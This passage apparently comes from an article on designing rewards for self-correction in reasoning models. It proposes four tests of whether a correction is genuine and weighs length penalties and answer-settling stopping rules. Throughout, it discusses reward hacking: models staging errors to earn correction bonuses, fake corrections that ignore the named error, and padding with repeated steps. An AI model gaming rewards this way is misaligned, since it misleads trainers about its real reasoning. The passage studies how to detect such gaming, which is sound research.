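The causal labels help a grader decide what a correction has to fix. Jiang and colleagues arrange errors in trees, with each error below the one that led to it. In one example from their judging prompt, a solution to the divisibility problem assumes that no number is on both lists, because 2 and 5 share no common factor, and then calculates 50 + 20 − 0 = 70. The false assumption is the root error, and the wrong total follows from it.

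When the researchers corrected a later error but left the one above it in place, that earlier error produced a new one within 15 steps in 84.2% of cases. When they corrected the root, the finished tree had 42% as many errors as when they left it alone. A model that changes 70 to 60 but still treats the lists as if they never overlap could easily repeat the mistake with multiples of 3 and 5. S4 addresses the overlap, so it deserves more credit than a step that only changes the total.

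Jiang and colleagues also measure how deep a reflection goes, much as method marks would. A stronger model writes the shortest ordered list of steps that would fix the error, and the reflection's score is the fraction of those steps it completes in order. For S3, the steps could be to notice that the lists overlap, identify the multiples of 10, count ten of them, and subtract 10 from 70. A reflection that stops at "some numbers are counted twice" would score 1/4, and S4 would score 4/4. The researchers used this measure only for analysis. As a training reward, it would need a cap on the total credit, or a model could gain by creating errors to fix.

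### Four tests of a correction

**Does the correction name the error?** This is the easiest test to apply, because a scorer needs only the text. S4 passes, but "Wait, let me make sure" fails because it names no error. A fake correction can pass by describing the overlap and then ignoring it. A staged error passes easily, because a model that makes a mistake on purpose can describe it accurately.

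Expressions of doubt are even weaker evidence of a real correction than a named error is. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) discusses self-correction as a habit of style. The Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian described how speakers pretended to regret their words so that a judge would think their speech unprepared. In Boggia's study, Claude models used emphatic corrections such as "not X, but Y" about twice as often as people in speeches, but only about a fifth as often in informal answers to questions. The study is small, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict adjustment for the number of comparisons. It also measured ordinary prose, so it does not show how often corrections in mathematical reasoning are only a habit. It does illustrate a problem with searching for set phrases, because only 17% of the passages that the detector flagged in Italian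 texts by people were real corrections.

**Does the answer depend on the correction?** A scorer can check whether later steps use the corrected value. This catches the fake correction above, because the model subtracts 70 after claiming to have corrected that number. A stricter test is to edit the correction and see whether the answer changes. If a researcher edits S4 to subtract 12 and reach 58, and the model then answers 58, the answer depends on S4. If the model still answers 60, the written correction may not have determined the answer. However, a capable model might notice the edit and calculate 60 again, so a real correction can fail this test. Staged errors pass both tests, because the model does use the correction.

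Jiang and colleagues used a related test of stability, in which they cut off solutions with right answers at various points and had the model complete each one 100 times. About 0.7% of completions from first solutions ended in a wrong answer, compared with about 18% from later solutions. Researchers could run the same test by cutting the solution immediately after S4. If many completions went back to 70, the correction would be unstable.

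**Would the model have made the error without a bonus?** To find out, developers need a second copy of the model, trained for the same time on the same problems but without a reward for corrections. Suppose this copy states the false total in 5 of 100 attempts, and the model trained with the bonus does so in 30. The roughly 25 extra mistakes suggest staging, but the comparison can't identify which 25 they are, so a trainer can't use it to score individual solutions. The bonus might also have caused them in some other way, such as by encouraging the model to rush its first attempts. Of the four tests, only this one directly measures the effect Ding and colleagues saw when their model began to submit wrong first answers. It also takes the most compute, because it requires a second training run.

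Researchers can test whether the model needed the detour in S3 and S4 by removing both steps, having the model continue from S2 many times, and comparing its success rate with the rate when the steps are left in. If success stays the same or improves, the model did not need the detour. Feng and colleagues found that success improved when they removed abandoned branches from failed solutions.

The continuations also show whether the mistake comes naturally to the model. If the model often writes 70 again after the deletion, it probably finds that step difficult, and its ability to write S4 is valuable. If it almost always goes straight to 60, S3 was a rare slip or a staged error, and the test cannot distinguish the two. A bonus may also have made staging so habitual that the model repeats the mistake after every deletion, which would make a staged error look genuine.

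Deleting a step to see whether the answer changes also undervalues checks. Removing the count of the 40 integers divisible by neither number leaves the answer at 60, so the check appears useless. A fairer test changes 60 to 70 before the check and measures how often the model then rejects 70. The model should notice the conflict if the check is an independent count, but it would accept either number after an empty reflection.

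The table summarises the results to expect in typical cases:

| Test | Honest correction | Staged error | Fake correction | Empty reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the error | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Later steps use the corrected value | Yes | Yes | No | No corrected value |
| The error is as common without a bonus | Yes | No | Not relevant | No error |
| Deletion lowers the success rate | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

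A scorer can apply the first two tests to every solution during training, and together they exclude most fake corrections and empty reflections. Neither excludes staged errors, so the reward has to be designed so that staging an error doesn't increase it. The other two tests require many samples, so they suit occasional audits better. If the audits are kept out of the reward, training also won't teach the model to pass them.

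### Repeated steps and length costs

A PRM that looks for false statements has no basis for rejecting a true one that the solution has already made. If the model writes "50 of them are multiples of 2" three times, each copy is as correct as S1. The models that Rahman and colleagues trained exploited a similar weakness by padding their solutions.

Mark schemes handle repetition more simply. In a question that asks for combinations of toppings, AQA tells examiners to ignore repeated combinations. A rubric for models could similarly list what a solution must achieve and credit each item once. The repeated S1 would then earn nothing, and the corrected solution would score the same as the clean one. However, someone would have to write such a list for every training problem, and it might miss valid methods. When a candidate's method is not among the examples, Scottish examiners use a general description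 of what each mark is for.

Ignoring extra text does not make a model stop writing it, so developers often add a cost for length. Jiang and colleagues tested a length penalty that encourages right answers to be concise. The table shows its effect on two models' solutions to the 2025 AIME:

| Model | Length penalty | Accuracy | Average tokens | Trees of errors per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | No | 68.9% | 11,589 | 6.8 |
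| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 66.7% | 6,854 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | No | 58.9% | 8,906 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 62.2% | 6,124 | 6.1 |

The penalty shortened the solutions by 41% and 31%, but the number of separate error trees fell by only about 13% in both models, so it removed much more of the text than of the mistakes. Accuracy changed by the equivalent of two or three answers out of 90, which is too few to show whether the penalty helped or hurt.

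A flat length penalty also lowers the score as much for S4 as for an empty reflection of the same length, so a penalty large enough to remove all empty reflections may remove some useful corrections and checks.

Timing could make the penalty more selective. Jiang and colleagues developed a rule that stops a model once its answer has settled. At regular intervals, the model gives 12 provisional answers to each of four differently worded prompts. It stops if the most common answer is the same for all four prompts and makes up at least 60% of the answers to each. On the 2025 AIME, this rule cut the average length of Qwen3-8B's responses from 12,490 tokens to 6,815, while accuracy stayed almost the same (61.1% before and 61.3% after). When Kang and colleagues stopped the same model at its first candidate answer, accuracy fell by several points. The newer rule may have avoided this loss because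 it lets the model continue while its answer is still changing.

A trainer could use the same signal to penalise length only after the answer has settled. If the provisional answers after S3 were divided between 60 and 70, the trainer would not penalise S4 but would penalise an empty reflection after S5. But if the model were already confident in 70, the penalty would begin before S4 and apply to the correction the model most needed to make. Confident wrong answers were rare in Jiang and colleagues' tests of the stopping rule, which stopped early on 62.1% of problems and stopped with a wrong answer on only 0.12%. They used the rule only to stop models while answering questions, so its effect as a training reward is unknown.
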